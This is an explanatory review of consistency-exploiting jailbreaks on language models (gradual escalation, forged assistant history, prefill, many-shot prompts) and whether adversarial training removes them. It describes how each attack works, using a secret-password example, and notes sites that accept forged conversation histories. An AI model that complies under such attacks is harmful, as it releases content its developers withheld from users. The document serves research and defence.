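# Can adversarial training remove attacks that exploit a language model's consistency with its earlier statements?

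## What is a consistency-exploiting attack, and what would it mean to remove it?

A large language model generates text one small piece at a time, computing each piece from all the text before it. Companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic build chat assistants on these models and train them to refuse certain requests, such as requests for help making a weapon. A consistency-exploiting attack tries to get a forbidden answer by making compliance look like a continuation of what the model has already said or done. The attacker may lead the model there in small steps, fake earlier replies in which the model complied, or write the first words of its answer. An obvious remedy is adversarial training, in which the model is trained on attacks paired with the responses it should have given. Whether this can remove the attacks depends a good deal on what counts as removal.

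### How a conversation reaches the model

The small pieces of text are tokens. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the company's public description of how its models should behave, gives "a word or piece of a word" as examples. At each step the model assigns a probability to every possible next token. Struppek, Gleave and Pelrine (2026), in *Exposing the Systematic Vulnerability of Open-Weight Models to Prefill Attacks*, write this as

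$$P_M(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

where $M$ is the model, $x$ is the input, $y_t$ is the token at step $t$ of the reply, and $y_{<t}$ stands for all the tokens of the reply so far. The software draws a token according to these probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats the calculation. Nothing in the formula records who wrote $y_{<t}$. Normally the model did, but the calculation runs in the same way if somebody else supplied the words.

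A model's context window limits how much text it can take in at once. OpenAI's developer guide *Conversation state* defines it as the maximum number of tokens in a single request, counting both input and output. According to Anthropic's *Many-shot jailbreaking* (2024), a typical window at the start of 2023 held about 4,000 tokens, the length of a long essay. A year later, some models could take a million or more, the length of several long novels.

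A language model receives a chat as one long string of tokens, in which special markers show where each message begins and what role it has. The system role contains standing instructions from whoever runs the application, the user role contains what the person typed, and the assistant role contains the model's own replies. Ackerman and Panickssery (2025), in *Mitigating Many-Shot Jailbreaking*, write that a model learns in training that system text is authoritative, that user text can contain anything, including harmful requests, and that assistant text is usually the model's own output and follows the rules. The model has therefore seen few assistant messages that break the rules.

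The model also keeps no memory between requests. By default the application resends the whole conversation each time, and it can send a conversation that never happened. Anthropic tells developers that they may write earlier assistant messages themselves, in *Using the Messages API*, its guide to the interface (API) that connects developers' programs to its models. OpenAI gives the example of a knock-knock joke in which the developer writes the assistant's "Who's there?" Developers have many ordinary reasons to do this, such as showing the model the style of answer they want.

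OpenAI's 2025 *Model Spec* gave assistant messages no authority and said the model should not let its own previous messages influence how it interprets higher-level principles. OpenAI acknowledged in the same document that its production models did not yet fully reflect it. OpenAI has since replaced that edition, as it announced in October 2026 in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*.

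A language model first learns from a vast body of general text. Developers then train it to be helpful and to decline harmful requests, using examples of good replies and reinforcement learning, which rewards replies that score well. Struppek and colleagues point out that this training often works by making the opening words of a refusal very likely straight after a harmful request. *Jailbreaking is (Mostly) Simpler Than You Think* (Russinovich and Salem, 2025) defines a jailbreak as any method that circumvents a system's safety protocols. Many jailbreaks don't exploit consistency. Some ask the model to play someone without scruples, and others append a string of odd characters found by computer search.

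### The four forms

Suppose that an assistant's system message contains a dummy password, "bluebird", and an instruction never to reveal it. If a user simply asks for the password, the assistant refuses. The password stands in for knowledge that a model picked up in training and that its developers taught it to withhold. (In a real attack nobody has to put the secret into the prompt, since the model already has it.)

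**Gradual escalation** is a real conversation that moves by small steps from acceptable requests to a forbidden one, with each request building on the model's previous reply. An attacker trying to get a secret password might ask why anyone would give an assistant a secret to keep, then what makes a password easy to remember, then whether this one is an ordinary word, and so on towards the password itself. *Great, Now Write an Article About That* (2024), by Russinovich, Salem and Ronen Eldan, introduced a well-known version called Crescendo, which opens with an innocuous question and makes few or no direct references to the goal. *PsychoPass* (2026), a study of such conversations, notes that a safety filter has little to detect if it scores each message in isolation.

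Consistency-exploiting attacks resemble the foot-in-the-door technique used on people, in which someone who has agreed to a small request becomes more likely to agree to a large one. In *Foot In The Door*, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024) built an automated attack based on this technique. When the model refuses a step, their program splits that step into smaller ones and tries again. They explain the attack's success by cognitive consistency theory, which holds that people feel tension when their actions and attitudes conflict and try to reduce it. The attack's success is weak evidence for this explanation, since a model that merely continues patterns in text could respond in the same way.

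**Forged history** consists of earlier assistant messages that the model did not write. The attacker submits a conversation in which the assistant appears to have discussed the password, said it was ready to share it, and asked whether the user wanted to see it. The final user message is "yes". Russinovich and Salem's attack works this way, and it needs neither a clever prompt nor a computer search. Unlike gradual escalation, it gives the model no chance to refuse the earlier steps.

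**Prefill** is text that someone other than the model places at the start of the model's reply, which the model then continues. Here it would be "The password is". In the notation above, the attacker fixes the first $k$ tokens of the reply as $\hat{y}_{1:k}$, and the model's own contribution starts with

$$y_{k+1} \sim P_M(\cdot \mid x, \hat{y}_{1:k}).$$

The prefilled opening takes up the first-token position, where training had made a refusal very likely. *J-Anchor* (2026), which proposes a defence, distinguishes short fixed openings of this kind from "deep" prefills, which run to several sentences or contain part of the answer. Developers have also used prefill for harmless purposes. Anthropic's guide shows a multiple-choice question where the developer begins the reply with "The answer is (" so that the model supplies only the letter.

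A **many-shot attack** is a prompt containing many invented exchanges in which an assistant complies, followed by the real request. For the password, the prompt might contain two hundred short exchanges in which users ask for other passwords and an assistant hands each one over. In *Many-shot Jailbreaking*, Anil, Durmus and colleagues generated such exchanges with a model that had not been trained to be harmless, shuffled them, and put the target question at the end. The attack uses in-context learning, in which a model picks up a pattern from the prompt without any change to its weights (the numbers that training adjusts). A standard, harmless example is a prompt that lists English words with their French translations so that the model translates the next English word. The context windows of early 2023 were too short to hold hundreds of full exchanges.

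The forms overlap. A many-shot prompt in the usual chat format is also a forged history with many fake exchanges, though it relies on repetition, while the forged offer relies on a single "yes".

### Who can mount each form

| Form | Person typing in a chat window | Developer with API access | Person running downloaded weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradual escalation | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Forged history | Only where the site accepts an unchecked history | Yes, with limits on some of the newest models | Yes |
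| Prefill | Normally no | Depends on the provider and the model | Yes |
| Many-shot attack | Only as a pasted transcript | Yes | Yes |

Anil and colleagues note that the plain many-shot attack requires inserting invented past messages, which products such as ChatGPT and Claude.ai do not let users do. A user can still paste a long transcript into one message, with made-up labels in place of the real role markers. Ackerman and Panickssery train and test against this variant because a company that hosts a model can strip the real markers from what the user types.

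Chatbots on smaller sites can be less secure. *When AI Meets the Web* (2025) reports that eight of the third-party chatbot plugins it examined, used on 8,000 websites in total, had the visitor's browser send the full conversation history with every message and never checked whether that history was genuine. Anyone who could edit a web request could forge the assistant's past replies without a developer account. Seven of the eight also accepted forged system messages.

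Model providers have partly restricted prefills and forged history. Anthropic's interface accepts a prefill only for Claude 4.5 and earlier models and returns an error for later ones. Anthropic's *Preserved thinking* describes a further check on several recent models. When a request includes a thinking block (an encrypted record of the model's reasoning), the interface verifies that the preceding conversation has not been altered. The check is meant to hinder distillation, the unauthorised use of one model's output to train another. It only partly limits forged history, because a developer can choose to have the block dropped and a conversation invented from scratch has no block to verify.

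As a more thorough defense, Russinovich and Salem propose that the provider keep the history on its own servers or attach a cryptographic signature that exposes any change. Either measure would stop most forged history at the interface without retraining the model. Neither helps against gradual escalation, where the history is genuine. They also help little once the weights are public, because a person who runs a model on their own machine can switch off any outside filter. Russinovich and Salem suggest that such a model would need the signature check built into its architecture. For gradual escalation and models with public weights, the defense has to come mostly from the model's own training.

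### Measuring success

Researchers usually report an attack success rate, the share of forbidden requests for which an attack obtains a harmful answer, as scored by a stated judge. The judge is often another language model, and the choice of judge affects the measured rate. When Wang and colleagues compared four automated judges on 96 conversations they had labelled by hand, GPT-4 detected 99% of the successful attacks and a smaller purpose-built classifier detected 72%.

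The number of tries matters at least as much. *PsychoPass* counts an escalating conversation as a success if a judge's score, on a scale from 0 to 1, reaches 0.8 at any point within eight turns. Russinovich and Salem gave their attack five trials per task, counted a success if any trial worked, and verified the outputs by hand. Struppek and colleagues used 23 kinds of prefill with five variants of each, which gives an attacker who can use them all 115 tries per request. Suppose a single try works 5% of the time and tries are independent. The probability that at least one try succeeds is then $1 - 0.95^5$, about 23%, with five tries and $1 - 0.95^{115}$, about 99.7%, with 115. The same model can therefore look fairly safe or very vulnerable depending on how many tries the attacker gets. To account for this, Struppek and colleagues also sent each request to the model 115 times without a prefill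 and compared the two success rates.

### What adversarial training aims at

Research on adversarial training began with image classifiers, and the formula from that work carries over to language models:

$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\left[\max_{a \in A} L(\theta;\, a(x),\, y)\right]$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the model's weights. $D$ is a collection of requests $x$, each paired with the response $y$ that the model should give, such as a refusal. $A$ is the set of attacks available to the attacker, and $a(x)$ is the request after attack $a$ has placed it after an invented conversation history or added a prefill after it. $L$ is the loss, which grows as the proper response becomes less likely and is usually $-\log P_\theta(y \mid a(x))$. $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over $D$.

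In the formula, the attacker first searches $A$ for the attack that maximizes the loss on each request. Training then adjusts $\theta$ to minimize that worst loss, and the attacker searches again against the new weights. If the worst loss for some request fell to 0.01, and $y$ covered every acceptable response, the model would respond acceptably to that request at least 99% of the time, whichever attack in $A$ it faced.

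Nobody can carry out the inner search exactly for text. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens there are $10^{50}$ possible prefills of just ten tokens. Most work on consistency-exploiting attacks does something simpler. Researchers collect $N$ attacks, write the proper response to each, and fine-tune the model (train it a little further) on the fixed set:

$$\min_{\theta}\; \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} L(\theta;\, a_i(x_i),\, y_i)$$

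Ackerman and Panickssery trained the model for one pass over about 4,000 examples, a mix of many-shot attacks and harmless material. Each attack prompt contained 8 to 65 invented exchanges and ended with a reply that broke the pattern.

This is a weaker goal than the formula suggests. It uses the average loss instead of the maximum, and a low average can hide a severe failure: if 999 attacks have a loss of 0.01 and one has a loss of 10, the average is about 0.02. The training set also includes only attacks that its collectors thought of, and it stays the same while the weights change, so nobody looks for new weaknesses that training may have left.

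Some methods train on more varied openings than one fixed phrase but don't search for the opening that does the most damage. *INSEP* (2026), a training method meant mainly to stop people from removing the refusals from downloaded weights, includes prefills in its training. At every step, it draws a new opening for each harmful prompt at random from a pool of 86, in registers from formal to terse.

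### Three standards of removal

The lowest standard is that **known attacks fail**, meaning that the model refuses the attacks in its training set and near copies of them. Fine-tuning on a fixed set of attacks trains for this directly. Meeting this standard has some practical value because many attackers copy prompts they find online, but a model could meet it by memorising the wording.

A more useful standard is that **unseen attacks of the same kind fail**. Researchers test this by keeping some attacks out of training. *INSEP* uses separate sets of reply openings for training and evaluation. Ackerman and Panickssery test on held-out examples from their training sources and on many-shot attacks built from two other sets of harmful questions. Such a test is stronger evidence when the unseen attacks differ more from the familiar ones. A model that has learned to recover from short affirmative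 openings, and passes a test on other short openings, may still continue a deep prefill that already contains half of the answer. Many-shot attacks can likewise be new in their questions, format or length, and a model that resists attacks that are new in one of these ways may not resist attacks that are new in another.

The strictest standard is that **no attack of that kind works**, however long it is or however much effort the attacker puts in. This corresponds to solving the min-max problem with $A$ as the set of, for example, all gradual escalations or all prefills. The standard must cover adaptive attacks, which an attacker designs or adjusts with knowledge of the defence. Anil and colleagues apply this standard when they ask whether training prevents harmful answers to many-shot prompts "at all context lengths".

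No language model can meet the strictest standard if it is taken literally. A model gives at least a tiny probability to every possible text, so an attacker with unlimited tries would eventually get a harmful answer just by asking. A fairer reading is that the attack should work no better than the plain request, no matter how long the prompt is or how many times the attacker tries. Finite tests can't prove that a model meets even this standard, although a single working attack would disprove it. Researchers therefore have to argue from how the model works or extrapolate from a trend, and for many-shot attacks they have to extrapolate to the full length of the context window. Ackerman and Panickssery kept their prompts within 8,192 tokens, less than a hundredth of the longest windows that Anthropic described in 2024.

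## Why do language models keep to what they appear to have said?

A language model learns by predicting text that people wrote, and most of what people write is consistent with what they wrote just before. A reviewer who opens by praising a film seldom condemns it two lines later. Someone who writes "Sure, here's my soup recipe" nearly always goes on to give the recipe. A model has to learn these patterns to predict such text well, and they also shape its own replies.

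A language model predicts each word from the text so far, so anything it appears to have said is evidence about what comes next. Suppose a user asks a chatbot whether a film is worth seeing. The model gives "Yes" a probability of 60% and "No" 40%, and the software randomly picks "No". A complaint is now likely to follow, and praise is unlikely. Once the model adds "the plot drags", the text contains both a verdict and a reason for it, and nothing in it shows how close the first choice was. The calculation would be the same if someone else had supplied the "No".

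### The same tendency without an attacker

The effect shows up in ordinary mistakes. In *How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball*, Zhang, Press and colleagues (2023) put 1,500 yes-or-no questions to ChatGPT and GPT-4 about whether a number is prime, whether any senator for a given state had attended a given college, and whether a list of flights connects two cities. Both models opened with yes or no more than 95% of the time. Such questions need several steps of working, which a model cannot fit into the calculation of a single word, and the opening word was often wrong. GPT-4 got about 17% of the questions right. It then gave reasons for its wrong answers. In one reply it denied that 9677 is prime and offered the factorisation 13 × 745, which comes to 9685. In a fresh conversation, GPT-4 answered that 13 is not a factor of 9677.

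When shown their own false supporting claims in a separate conversation, GPT-4 rejected 87% of them and ChatGPT rejected 67%, so missing knowledge can't explain most of these claims. The percentages may be somewhat high, because every claim tested was false and a model that tends to answer "no" would score well. Asking the models to reason before answering removed many of the errors. But in about 95% of the cases where GPT-4 still went wrong, its reasoning contained false claims of the same kind, which followed from an earlier mistake.

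Newer models make fewer such mistakes, but one mistake still tends to be followed by another. Chakrabarti (2026), in *Reliability Scales Inversely*, checked long factual answers from the Qwen3 family of open models claim by claim. In the smallest model, a claim was 1.08 times as likely to be unsupported after an unsupported claim as after a supported one. In a model with 8 billion parameters (weights), the ratio was 1.71. The larger model's ratio was higher partly because it went wrong less often after a supported claim, 29% of the time against 74%. The ratio stayed above one when Chakrabarti looked separately at answers that mixed supported and unsupported claims, which weakens the explanation that hard topics alone produce runs of errors, without quite ruling it out.

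In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) tested how errors in a model's earlier answers affect its later ones. They gave models a list of common five-letter words, each with a number attached. At every turn the model received one word and had to add its number to a running total. The researchers then rewrote the conversation so that a chosen share of the model's earlier answers was wrong, and measured accuracy at turn 100. They counted an answer as correct if the latest addition was right, even when the total it started from was wrong. Accuracy fell as the share of planted errors rose. Models with more than 200 billion parameters were almost perfect when the history had no errors, but they also got worse when it did.

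This forged history contains arithmetic mistakes rather than harmful content. The models had not written those mistakes, but they went on to make more.

The effect disappeared in Qwen3 models that write out private reasoning before they answer. Their accuracy held steady even when every earlier answer was wrong. Sinha and colleagues suggest two reasons. Reinforcement learning rewards these models for getting the task right, which may weaken their tendency to produce the most likely continuation. The software also deletes the reasoning from earlier turns, so the model starts fresh on each turn, and its reasoning did not refer back to the old answers. Deleting the earlier turns also helped models without private reasoning, but telling them to check their work helped only partly. The result is encouraging but narrow, because the models only had to add two numbers again to avoid repeating earlier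 errors, and most tasks are harder to redo.

Real conversations contain milder cases. *Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?* (Huang, Choshen and colleagues, 2026) tested four models, including GPT-5.2, on stored chats between people and chatbots. In one chat, the user asked for code using one method of plotting complicated data, then asked for a different method instead. When the earlier reply was in the context, the model carried over a setting that didn't belong in the new code and caused a bug, but it wrote correct code when that reply was removed. Replacing every earlier assistant reply with a one-sentence summary often left the quality of answers unchanged or better, as judged by GPT-5. In the main tests, the earlier replies came from the stored chats, so the models were mostly following words they hadn't written.

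Wan, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Conversational Inertia in Multi-Turn Agents*, found similar copying in agents, systems in which a model takes many actions in a row. The models imitated their own previous responses as if they were examples to follow. This is in-context learning, which many-shot attacks also use, but here it was unintended.

### A worked example

*Bayesian scaling laws for in-context learning* (Arora, Jurafsky and colleagues, 2024) describes a model as if it held beliefs about which task the text belongs to and revised them after each example using Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence. "Belief" here means only a number that summarises the model's predictions.

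Take two possibilities: the text shows an assistant that complies with forbidden requests ($C$), or one that refuses them ($R$). If each invented exchange is $r$ times as probable under $C$ as under $R$, then after $n$ exchanges

$$\frac{P(C \mid n)}{P(R \mid n)} = \frac{P(C)}{P(R)} \times r^{n}.$$

Suppose the probability that the assistant is compliant starts at 1%, or odds of 1 to 99, and each example triples those odds. Four examples raise the odds to 81 to 99, a probability of 45%, and a fifth raises them to 243 to 99, or 71%.

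If safety training cuts the starting belief a hundredfold, to 0.01%, the odds start at 1 to 9,999. The attacker then needs only four more examples, nine instead of five, to raise the belief above one half.

| Examples in the prompt | Start 1%, each example 3 to 1 | Start 0.01%, each example 3 to 1 | Start 1%, examples uninformative |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 0.01% | 1% |
| 4 | 45% | 0.8% | 1% |
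| 5 | 71% | 2.4% | 1% |
| 8 | 98.5% | 40% | 1% |
| 9 | 99.5% | 66% | 1% |

The last column shows the effect of training that changes $r$ instead. When an invented exchange is equally probable under both hypotheses, $r$ equals 1, and no number of examples changes the belief. Bringing $r$ close to 1 helps a good deal but isn't enough. With $r$ at 1.1 and a starting belief of 1%, the attacker can raise the belief above one half with 49 examples, which is a short prompt by current standards.

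Arora and colleagues found that ordinary safety training mostly changes a model's starting beliefs, which is weaker than changing its underlying knowledge. They fitted their formula to two versions of Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, one before and one after the training that turns it into an assistant. The assistant had a lower starting belief in harmful behaviour, but with enough examples that belief still rose to the maximum. They also trained small models from scratch on artificial text from five sources, then fine-tuned them to favour one source. Small amounts of fine-tuning changed the starting beliefs much more than the models' knowledge of each source, and larger models needed more fine-tuning before their starting beliefs changed. A method that trains on pairs of preferred and rejected outputs did change that knowledge, but it also lowered the probabilities for the preferred source.

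### Where the example departs from the measurements

The worked example overstates how quickly the attack works. Anil and colleagues measured the negative logarithm of the probability of a harmful answer, which is large when the answer is unlikely and zero when it is certain. In their data this quantity follows a power law, so each doubling of the number of examples shrinks it by the same proportion, apart from a possible floor. In the worked example, if the model gives the harmful answer whenever it takes the assistant to be compliant, the quantity is 0.34 after five examples, 0.0017 after ten and 0.00000003 after twenty, so the first doubling divides it by about 200 and the second by about 60,000.

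The trouble is the assumption that every example is fresh evidence. The hundredth compliant exchange adds little to the ninety-nine before it. Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, let the evidence pile up more slowly:

$$\log \frac{P(C \mid N)}{P(R \mid N)} = b + \gamma N^{1-\alpha}$$

Here $N$ is the number of examples, $b$ is the starting log-odds, $\gamma$ is the strength of the evidence, and $\alpha$ sets how fast further examples lose value. Setting $\alpha = 0$ gives the worked example again. With $\alpha = 0.5$ and the other numbers unchanged, the attacker needs 18 examples if the starting belief is 1% and 71 if it is 0.01%. Lowering the starting belief therefore helps more than the worked example suggests, because it multiplies the number of examples needed by about four instead of adding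 four, but it doesn't stop an attacker who has room for 71 examples.

The formula predicts well within its range. Bigelow and colleagues showed Llama 3.1 8B up to 128 yes-or-no answers typical of a trait such as narcissism, and estimated how many it would take before the model's own answers tipped the same way. They repeated this while pushing the model's internal activity towards or away from the trait. Across these settings, the predicted and observed tipping points correlated at 0.97.

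However, Bigelow and colleagues added the slowdown to match a power law seen in earlier measurements, rather than deriving it from Bayes' rule, and their formula still differs from a strict power law for very long prompts. Arora and colleagues compared their own formula with three rivals on seven real models and found that most differences in fit were not statistically significant. They conclude that the behaviour of language models is compatible with a Bayesian account, but don't claim to have proved it. The account is still useful for a question about training because it separates how unlikely a behaviour is at the start from how much weight the model gives each new example.

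### Does a model go by the label or the style?

The examples so far have counted as the assistant's words, but a pasted transcript sits between the markers for the user's turn. If a model relied strictly on those markers to tell who is speaking, a transcript would give it no evidence about how the assistant behaves.

In June 2026, Willison (2026) drew attention on his weblog to *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* by Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026), which suggests that models don't work this way. He quotes a line from a blog version of the paper, that defence will remain "a perpetual whack-a-mole game" until models achieve genuine role perception. The researchers built probes, simple classifiers that read a network's internal activity and estimate which role it assigns to each token. To stop the probes from telling roles apart by style, they trained them on ordinary web text, with each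 passage wrapped in the markers of every role in turn. Only the markers differed between roles, so the probes could learn only the markers' effect inside the network.

The researchers then tried the probes on a conversation about gardening that included a model's private reasoning. With the correct markers in place, the probe assigned an average probability of 85% that this text was reasoning. The figure was 83% with all the markers removed and 85% with the whole conversation wrapped in user markers. In that last case, the probability that the text was user text was 2%. In a larger test on four models, the researchers took messages that people had typed and labelled them as the output of a software tool. The probes still gave them a 76% to 88% probability of being user text.

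This affects behaviour too. Ye and colleagues wrote user messages that combined a harmful request with fabricated reasoning in favour of complying. Six OpenAI models that had resisted nearly all the plain requests complied with these about 60% of the time. When another model reworded the same argument so that it no longer sounded like the target's reasoning, the success rate fell from 61% to 10%. Absurd justifications worked almost as well as plausible ones. All six models reason before answering, so the immunity that Sinha and colleagues found in arithmetic does not extend to every kind of false history.

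Anil and colleagues had seen a related effect in many-shot prompts. When they replaced the usual speaker labels with substitutes, the model's internal representation of the substitutes came to resemble that of the real labels as the examples accumulated. The model thus seems to learn from a long transcript both who is speaking and what that speaker does.

Labels do have some effect, though. *Self-Attribution Bias* (2026) reports that models judge an action as safer and more correct when they take it to be their own. Telling a model that it had performed the action made very little difference, but placing the action in an earlier assistant turn rather than in the user's turn made much more. The bias was largest when the model had itself produced the action, which suggests that it recognises its own output in some way. Position and style both carry information, and the experiments by Ye and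 colleagues concern cases where the two conflict.

When an attacker sends a forged history through a developer's interface, the role markers and the writing style need not conflict. The invented replies carry genuine assistant markers and may imitate the assistant's style perfectly, so a model that read every marker correctly would still treat them as its own. Identifying roles more accurately would help most against pasted transcripts. It would not help against gradual escalation, because there the assistant did write the earlier replies.

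Ye and colleagues conclude that current models resist this kind of attack when the text resembles attacks from their training, rather than by identifying where the text came from. Resistance based on resemblance fails when an attacker finds a wording that looks unfamiliar, while resistance based on the text's source should carry over to new wordings. Their probes covered four models of 20 to 120 billion parameters, so larger models may separate roles better.

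### A wish to be consistent?

The rival explanation, a humanlike wish to be consistent, has two main versions in psychology. *Stabilising Generative Models of Attitude Change* (2026) covers both. In Leon Festinger's theory of cognitive dissonance, people seek consistency because conflicting thoughts are uncomfortable. Daryl Bem's theory of self-perception is that people infer their own attitudes from what they see themselves do, with no need for discomfort.

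Wang and colleagues propose that a model that has agreed to a small request comes to see itself as willing to cooperate, and that a later refusal would clash with this self-image. They also use cognitive consistency to explain jailbreaks that rely on role-play, fictional framing or threats. Because the theory fits so many jailbreaks so easily, it gives little guidance on which training would stop any one of them.

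*Kernels of Selfhood* (2025) provides some more direct evidence, using a classic experiment from dissonance research. People who write an essay against their own views tend to shift towards the position they argued, and they shift more if they believe they chose freely to write it. GPT-4o showed a similar pattern, and it also shifted more when it appeared to have a choice. This is striking because, logically, the choice should not matter. But GPT-4o learned from a great deal of writing by people who behave this way, and a good predictor of human text would reproduce the pattern whether or not anything in it resembled discomfort.

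*How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change* (Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues, 2025) reports a cleaner test, in which models chose between two latitudes for a city, received advice from a fictitious second model, and then gave a final answer. In some trials the model could see its first answer, and in others the researchers had replaced it with "xx". Google's Gemma 3 12B changed its answer 32.5% of the time when the first answer was hidden and 13.1% of the time when it was visible. It never changed a visible answer when the advice agreed with it or when no advice was given.

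An ideal reasoner answering a geography question would gain nothing from rereading its own guess, because it still has the knowledge that produced the guess. Kumaran and colleagues therefore describe a drive to stay consistent with earlier commitments. Predicting text would have the same result, because speakers who have said "b" usually stand by "b". The models also gave contradictory advice more weight than Bayes' rule allows, so whatever favours consistency does not make them stubborn in general.

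The two explanations lead to different predictions when the compliant words belong to somebody else. A drive to honour one's own commitments should then have less effect. Anil and colleagues swapped the labels in a many-shot prompt, so that the answers appeared under the user's name and the questions under the assistant's. This changed the starting probability of the undesired answer, but adding examples raised that probability at about the same rate as before. They also varied the topics. Examples from one narrow topic failed to produce harmful answers on another, while examples from many other topics succeeded. This is what we would expect if the model treats the examples as evidence, since compliant answers on a range of topics, unlike answers on just one, suggest an assistant that complies with anything.

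The weak effect of stated authorship in *Self-Attribution Bias* also supports the statistical explanation. A person who learns that they did something questionable has a motive to excuse it, however they find out. The models were affected far more by the layout of the conversation than by being told that the action was theirs. On this evidence the statistical explanation is the better one, and the results can be explained without the discomfort that Festinger proposed. Bem's theory survives in part, because inferring an attitude from a record of behaviour is close to what the Bayesian account describes.

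How well training works should depend on which explanation is right. If all four forms of attack exploit a single drive for consistency, then weakening that drive, or giving the model a firmer image of itself as an assistant that refuses, should help against all of them. If the statistical account is right, the results should be less even. Training that only makes compliance less likely at the start should leave the model open to longer prompts. Training that changes what the model infers from a history of compliance should work better, but perhaps only for the kinds of history it includes. A model that has learned to discount pasted transcripts may still be vulnerable when someone else has begun its reply, where refusal often depends on the first few words.

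Zhang and colleagues suggested fine-tuning models on text in which a wrong answer is followed by an apology and then the right answer, so that a bad start no longer predicts a bad continuation. But this kind of training could go too far. Anil and colleagues found that harmless tasks, such as answering trivia questions, follow the same kind of power laws as many-shot attacks. They warn that if the same mechanism underlies both, it may be hard to block the attacks without damaging in-context learning. For example, a model that ignored every example in its prompt would be safe from many-shot attacks but could no longer pick up a house style from three sample letters.

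## Does training on many-shot attacks stop them or only delay them?

Two studies tested whether training on many-shot attacks still protects a model as the attacks get longer, and they reached different conclusions. In 2024, Anil and colleagues found that the training only forced attackers to use more examples. A year later, Ackerman and Panickssery found that it removed most of the advantage of adding examples. Panickssery worked on both studies, and the methods are similar enough to compare.

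### The power law

Anil and colleagues worked mostly on Claude 2.0, an Anthropic model from 2023. It gave harmful answers to requests involving deception about 1% of the time after 8 examples, 18% after 32 and 73% after 205. For violent or hateful requests, the rate was zero after 16 examples and 39% after 205. The rates were still climbing at the longest prompts, which had nearly 70,000 tokens.

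Success rates are a poor guide to what happens in short prompts. They can stay at zero while the harmful answer becomes a hundred times likelier, going from one chance in a million to one in ten thousand. So the researchers also took ready-made harmful answers and read off the probability that the model gave to each one after $n$ examples. The averages followed

$$\text{NLL}(n) = C\,n^{-\alpha} + K.$$

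The negative log-likelihood (NLL) is minus the natural logarithm of that probability. An NLL of 1 means a probability of 37% and an NLL of 8 means 0.03%, so the attacker wants a low NLL. $C$ sets how unlikely the harmful answer is in a short prompt. If $K$ is zero, $C$ is the NLL after one example. The exponent $\alpha$ sets how fast added examples lower the NLL. Each doubling of $n$ multiplies the first term by $2^{-\alpha}$, cutting it by 29% if $\alpha$ is 0.5 and by 16% if it is 0.25. $K$ is the floor that the NLL approaches as the prompt grows.

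When $K$ is zero, taking logarithms gives

$$\log \text{NLL} = \log C - \alpha \log n,$$

a straight line on a graph with logarithmic axes. The intercept is $\log C$, and $\alpha$ is the steepness of the downward slope. Anil and colleagues treat the intercept as a measure of how the model behaves with no examples at all, although the formula breaks down at $n = 0$. An appendix gives a variant, $C(1 + n/n_c)^{-\alpha} + K$, which stays finite there and fits short prompts better. The extra constant $n_c$ sets roughly how many examples it takes before the curve starts to fall steeply.

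Anil and colleagues found the same power law on harmless tasks in the base model behind Claude 2.0, before Anthropic trained it into an assistant, so the law is not a by-product of safety training. They also worked out a simplified case in which one part of the network averages a signal from each example. As the number of examples $n$ grows, the average varies less, and the gap between the expected success rate and its limit shrinks in proportion to $1/n$, a power law with an exponent of 1. They did not check whether real models work this way.

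Within the Claude 2.0 family, larger models had larger exponents, so they learned faster from examples and needed fewer harmful ones before they gave a harmful answer. If that pattern continues, the attack will get easier as models improve, unless their training counteracts it.

### What a change in each number is worth

Suppose an attack succeeds once the NLL has fallen to 1, and $K$ is zero. Setting $C n^{-\alpha} = 1$ and solving for $n$ gives

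$$n = C^{1/\alpha}.$$

With $C = 8$ and $\alpha = 0.5$, the attacker needs $8^2 = 64$ examples. The table shows how that number changes with different kinds of training, and when the attacker adds a second jailbreak that halves $C$.

| Case | $C$ | $\alpha$ | $K$ | Examples needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 8 | 0.5 | 0 | 64 |
| Training doubles $C$ | 16 | 0.5 | 0 | 256 |
| Training doubles $C$, second jailbreak halves it | 8 | 0.5 | 0 | 64 |
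| Training halves $\alpha$ | 8 | 0.25 | 0 | 4,096 |
| Training halves $\alpha$, second jailbreak halves $C$ | 4 | 0.25 | 0 | 256 |
| Training raises the floor | 8 | 0.5 | 1.5 | No number is enough |

An attacker can make up for a doubled $C$ by using four times as many examples, even though the doubling lowers the probability of the harmful answer after one example from about 1 in 3,000 to about 1 in 9 million. If each example takes 350 tokens, the 256 examples needed after doubling $C$ take about 90,000 tokens, which fits easily in many current context windows. The 4,096 examples needed after halving $\alpha$ would take 1.4 million tokens, more than a million-token window can hold.

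If the floor is above the threshold, the attack counts as stopped at any prompt length, but it can still sometimes succeed. With a floor of $K = 1.5$, the probability of the harmful answer approaches 22% in very long prompts, and an attacker with five independent tries would succeed about 72% of the time. A floor of 7 would keep the probability below 0.1% per try.

The rows with a second jailbreak cover attackers who combine methods. Anil and colleagues added a known trick, a line in which the assistant seems to have agreed already, to every example and to the final question. This made harmful answers more likely at every prompt length they tried. Adding strings of odd characters found by computer search helped a great deal when there were no examples, but much less in longer prompts. A second jailbreak that lowers the intercept cancels the gain from training that raised it, so the attacker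 again needs 64 examples. A smaller exponent gives only partial protection, since the second jailbreak still reduces the number of examples needed from 4,096 to 256. If the exponent were zero, added examples would have no effect, and the second jailbreak would have to succeed by itself.

### Training on short attacks

Before training on the attack itself, Anil and colleagues measured how the ordinary training that turns a model into a safe assistant changed the intercept and exponent. Supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning both raised the intercept, but neither lowered the exponent.

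The supervised fine-tuning data consisted of prompts with one to ten invented exchanges. The questions in those exchanges, the answers, and the final question could each be harmful or harmless, which makes eight combinations. In all eight, the model was trained to give a harmless reply. As training went on, harmful answers to short prompts became less likely. But in tests with up to 30 exchanges, the exponent and the floor hardly changed. Each doubling of the number of exchanges still helped the attacker by about the same proportion.

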